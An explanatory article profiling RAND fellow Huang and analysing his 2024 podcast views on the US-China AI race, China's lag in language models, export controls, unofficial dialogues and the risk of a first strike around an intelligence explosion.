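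A RAND fellow is not a government employee. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident*, a job advertisement, describes the organisation as nonpartisan and says that White House decision-makers regularly use its centre's research. RAND researchers can influence policy this way, but they do not issue export licences or write the rules. Some move into government for a time. RAND's *Howard Wang*, a political scientist's staff page, lists him as on loan to the Office of the Secretary of Defense as a China adviser in 2024–2025. That was a separate position with its own title and dates, and no comparable entry for Huang has come to light.

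### Government posts, Politico and TIME

No public source found shows that Huang has held a post in a US agency, the White House or Congress. In the 2024 interview he said he worked "in US policy", just after the host introduced him as a RAND fellow. He named no office or official duty, so the remark could refer simply to his fellowship.

His profiles from the Marshall Scholarship, Oxford's politics department and the Initiative list no government job. Searches of White House and Commerce Department material, speaker biographies and recent news found no record of one either, and a search for a personal website found nothing. The searches did not cover Congress, the State Department, the National Security Council or the government's AI Safety Institute, and junior staff often have no public page.

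The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts, lists Huang as a RAND fellow and a special assistant at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy. It also lists a research post on Chinese political economy in Harvard's economics department and an internship at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. The page has no date or named author. It also counts the Oxford doctorate among his credentials, although the university lists him as a current student, so it is weak evidence for jobs that neither Oxford page mentions.

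The Initiative also says that Foreign Affairs, Politico and TIME have "featured" Huang's analysis. He wrote the Foreign Affairs piece with Drexel. The profile gives no title or date for the Politico and TIME pieces, and searches did not find them, so it is unclear whether Huang wrote them or was only quoted in them.

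## The 2024 interview on Chinese AI and the risk of war

Huang gave the fullest public account of his views in an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast released on 18 July 2024, a conversation of about two hours and twenty minutes with the host, Luisa Rodriguez. Eleven weeks earlier he had spoken on a similar subject at Nuffield College, Oxford. Nuffield College's *China’s AI Capabilities, Governance, and International Engagement* (2024) lists that talk as a meeting of a working group on cyber strategy. No other public talk by Huang on AI has been found.

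Another notice of the Nuffield talk, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Technology & Security Nexus* (2024), includes a speaker biography that adds two details about his career. It lists the RAND fellowship, so he had started there by 1 May 2024. It also describes him as an external adviser at the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though external advisers are not normally civil servants.

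### The race and three ways out of it

Rodriguez first asked whether China and the West were racing to build superhuman AI. Huang thought they partly were, because many American national security officials see it that way, engineers in Shenzhen are anxious to catch up, and the Chinese government wants to win. But he would bet that an engineer at Google DeepMind thinks less about Baidu or Alibaba than about OpenAI and Anthropic.

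What worried him most was recklessness. Imagine an autonomous weapon that responds in a tenth of a second, where a human needs minutes, but sometimes kills the wrong people. If China deploys it, the United States may feel forced to do the same, although both would prefer that neither had it. Huang called this a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some invented scores show the structure, with the American score first:

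| | China holds back | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rushing always gains a country one point, so both rush and get 1 instead of 3.

Huang saw three ways out of an AI race. The first is for the United States to be so far ahead that there is no race, and he credited the export controls with opening such a gap. The second is for governments to coordinate. They can tie AI to other issues, so that a government that breaks a promise on AI loses something elsewhere, and they can develop technical ways to check whether the other side is training models above an agreed threshold. The third is to make a credible commitment to share the benefits, so that the rival believes losing would not be so bad.

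The scores show why he needed more than one of these. If a country that rushes alone loses 2 points in trade, it gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. But if it expects its rival to rush, it still prefers to rush too, because 1 is better than 0. Tying issues together therefore makes a deal possible, but each side still needs evidence that the other is keeping to it. Sharing is more powerful because if a country that wins alone hands over half of its 4 points, both countries get 2, and holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other does. But the winner has to share after the race is over, when its rival has little power to make it do so.

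In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Graylin rejects the common starting assumption that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. If he is right, the two countries are already closer to the version with the trade penalty, and the main obstacle is that neither believes the other would stop.

### How far behind China was

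In mid-2024, Huang estimated that China was about one and a half to two years behind in large language models. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had models close to GPT-4, which he believed OpenAI had trained in the middle or at the end of 2022. He thought China was already at the frontier in computer vision.

He blamed the gap largely on compute. When he was in Beijing in 2023, he heard about labs combining old and new Nvidia processors with Huawei chips and even gaming cards, in systems that crashed every few days. By 2024 they had enough imported hardware to match GPT-4, but he called it an open question whether they could reach GPT-5 or GPT-6. He did not think they were catching up very fast.

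Chinese models have since come much closer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model on 3 December 2026 among those whose trained parameters anyone can download. Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

The fall from two years to three months exaggerates the change, because the two figures measure different things. Huang counted from when OpenAI trained GPT-4, while Raschka counts from when a company released a closed model with the same score. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by release date Huang's gap would have been about 16 months. Huang was also roughly judging Chinese language models in general, whereas Raschka uses one index and considers only open-weight models. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

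*How far behind is open-source AI?* offers a fairer comparison, since it uses release dates throughout. It puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024, with the gap later shrinking to about 2–3.5 months. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. Huang had warned in 2024 that companies tune their models to well-known tests. All these estimates are still well below 16 months, and China's best models have passed the level at which he thought the chip shortage might stop them.

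### Why a country that is behind still matters

Huang argued that China could contribute to an AI catastrophe without leading the field. For one thing, American companies might give their models away. Meta was about to release a Llama model near the level of GPT-4, and a Chinese group could download it, remove the safeguards and build it into a larger system. Five days after the episode came out, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka places 71 days behind the best closed model of the time.

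That flow has now mostly reversed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December 2026, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Huang also worried that China might release a dangerous system for anyone to use, and this gap makes that worry more pressing.

China could also steal a model. Huang doubted that the three or four leading American companies could withstand state hackers. Distillation is a milder form of copying, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers without needing access to the original's parameters. Mahmood testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that all the major US AI companies had accused Chinese firms of doing this.

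Finally, some dangerous AI systems need little compute. Huang pointed out that biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need orders of magnitude less than the largest language models. An AI agent for cyberattacks might not need broad reasoning ability. China already had enough chips for such systems, so the export controls he supported could do little about this risk.

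He also counted slower social harms as catastrophic, including the use of AI to entrench authoritarian rule. A dictator normally has to keep some people happy, such as the officials and police who carry out repression. If machines do that work, the ruler could have almost no one to keep happy and would face fewer limits. Huang cited "AI-tocracy", a paper by the economist Martin Beraja, which found that Chinese police bought more AI surveillance after unrest and that the purchases made later protests less likely. That is good evidence that surveillance helps a government stay in power, but it doesn't show that the government can do without its police.

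### The temptation to strike first

The interview includes a scenario set in 2040, in which AI systems are close to matching humans in almost every field, including AI research. The chips used to train these systems can also run vast numbers of copies of them, so progress could become extremely fast once a country decides to go ahead. Huang called this an intelligence explosion.

If the United States were about to take that step, a Chinese leader might conclude that America would dominate for the rest of history and launch a nuclear attack while there was still time. Huang also feared that China might reach the threshold and go ahead without consulting anyone.

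The attack could be a calculated decision. A Chinese leader might rate the likely result of a war at 10 out of 100 and life under permanent American dominance at 5, which would make war the slightly better option. If the leader believed an American promise to share the benefits, and so rated losing the race at 40, the leader would have no reason to attack. In Huang's argument, sharing therefore weakens both the motive to race and the motive to strike.

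The scenario would require the Chinese leadership to recognise the threshold in time, believe that American dominance would be permanent, and think that a strike could prevent it despite American retaliation. Huang said he was describing a very particular case and gave no probability for it. His broader claim, that large shifts in power make international politics unstable, is easier to accept. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) likewise warns that conflict could become more likely if either country achieves artificial general intelligence, but adds that its emergence could also encourage cooperation.

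Huang proposed that countries decide jointly. He wanted China, India and Mozambique involved, with enough expertise to understand the choice and enough power to affect it. Several countries might have their hands on the button, and nobody would press it until they agreed. He did not explain what would happen if one of them refused.

### Who makes AI policy in China

According to Huang, the biggest Western misunderstanding is to treat China as a single actor. At least three bodies regulate AI. The Cyberspace Administration is the internet censor and has the strongest powers. The Ministry of Science and Technology publishes ethics principles and sent its vice minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, and a think tank under it writes standards for testing AI. The powerful National Development and Reform Commission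 also has a role in AI development. Huang said people in several of these bodies claim to be in charge.

He saw this confusion as an opportunity, because outsiders could still influence the result. Chinese scholars drafting possible AI laws were reading American policy documents and meeting Western researchers. He borrowed a comparison with climate policy from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI governance. Chinese newspapers once described climate change as an excuse for rich countries to hold back poor ones, but official attitudes changed after smog covered Beijing and green technology began to look profitable.

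China's existing rules were mainly about controlling information. The Cyberspace Administration had regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI much faster than Western governments had. But its generative AI rules covered services open to the public, not models inside a lab, so they would not stop a company from training a dangerous system. Huang thought the same bureaucracy could enforce safety rules if Beijing wanted it to. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so safety researchers can use a term that officials already care about.

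Huang also describes chip policy as the work of many people. Local governments run their own semiconductor funds and specialise. Wuhan's policy mentions equipment for making memory chips, Shanghai is seeking an independent supply chain for advanced chips, and Guangzhou and Shenzhen work on packaging. Huang drew on *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* by the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang, who argues that the central government created incentives for local officials to adapt and learn.

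He compared this to machine learning. Nobody can write rules that reliably distinguish cats from dogs, but a programmer can choose a measure of error, called a loss function, and train a system to reduce it. On this view, Beijing's task is to choose good incentives and take the results into account.

Wuhan lost between $2 billion and $8 billion on HSMC, a chip company. Huang said its founders included someone he thought had been an alcohol dealer and someone with only a primary education. He connected this with the corruption scandal in the Big Fund and concluded, as in the Foreign Affairs article, that Chinese officials learn from such mistakes. He put the fund's first round at $30–40 billion, well above the $19 billion given in the article.

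Complexity thinking explains why one spectacular failure did not end the programme. It is less useful for forecasting, because almost any failure can count as a lesson under it. Testing it would require stating in advance which mistakes a learning system should stop making, and by when.

### The track two dialogue

Rodriguez mentioned that Huang was helping to run a "track two" dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Track one talks are official talks between governments, track two talks are between people outside government, such as academics, company staff or retired officials, and "track 1.5" talks include both serving officials and outsiders. Huang would not discuss the dialogue and said only that he hoped to say more soon. No later public account of it has been found, so its organisers, members and results remain unknown.

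DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in May 2024 official American and Chinese envoys held their countries' first bilateral dialogue on AI in Geneva, at about the same time as experts from both countries met unofficially in Thailand. The experts could not commit their governments to anything, so they could speak more freely. Nothing connects Huang with the Thailand meeting.

Unofficial talks can still reach officials. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by Xiao and Zhu, describes a series of such talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The series held two dialogues a year, even when US-China relations were at their worst, met in third countries and invited official observers. Huang praised it for its work on military AI. He also hoped that unofficial talks would show each side whom to call in a crisis. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, sees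 such talks as a possible step towards international institutions but warns that they could also do harm.

Huang wanted channels that would survive bad relations between the US and Chinese governments. In 2026 ChinaTalk noted that the two governments had not held an AI safety dialogue for two years, while the organisation Concordia AI counted 12 track two dialogues between China and the West. In May 2026 China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Pekingnology later reported that the first talks were planned for mid-September.

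### Holding China back while building trust

Huang wanted the United States to keep China short of advanced chips while persuading China to trust it. He argued that these aims were compatible. A secure lead would let Americans negotiate without worrying about being overtaken, and the controls were meant to be narrow. China should be able to buy chips for shopping apps and TikTok, but not for systems that threaten human rights or American security. The promise to share benefits would give China a reason to accept second place.

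Huang's history of the chip controls shows why Beijing would find it hard to believe they are narrow. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia sold China weaker versions of its best AI chips. Chinese companies trained good models on those chips, so the United States blocked them too in 2023. Huang expected more updates as the technology changed. Each update may be reasonable, but a Chinese official would see a limit that moves whenever China succeeds. Huang reported that Chinese diplomats had accused an unnamed country of seeking hegemony through "small clubs", which he took to mean the United States and its controls.

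Americans don't agree on the purpose either, so China can hardly be sure that it is limited. Wiblin quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, as saying on the same podcast in 2025 that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal.

The promise to share benefits was also weak. When Rodriguez asked for a signal that might reassure the Chinese government, Huang suggested helping developing countries to use AI. That might improve America's reputation, but it offers China very little. He did not propose a treaty, a fund or any other arrangement that would bind a future American government.

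A deeper conflict with the 2040 scenario is that the very large lead needed to end the race might also convince a Chinese leader that American dominance was about to become permanent. Such a lead strengthens the motive to strike unless China already believes it will get a share, so the sharing arrangement would have to come first, or at least grow along with the lead. Huang listed both the lead and the sharing arrangement as ways out of the race but did not put them in order.

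His case is stronger for modest agreements. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment on verifying nuclear tests while they were still rivals. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has kept the think tank's dialogue with China going, because both governments see that AI could cause unintended escalation. Rivals can agree on that basis to crisis contacts or limits on military AI, even with export controls in place. Joint control of an intelligence explosion would require far more, since each side would have to give up a possible decisive advantage and believe that the other had done the same.
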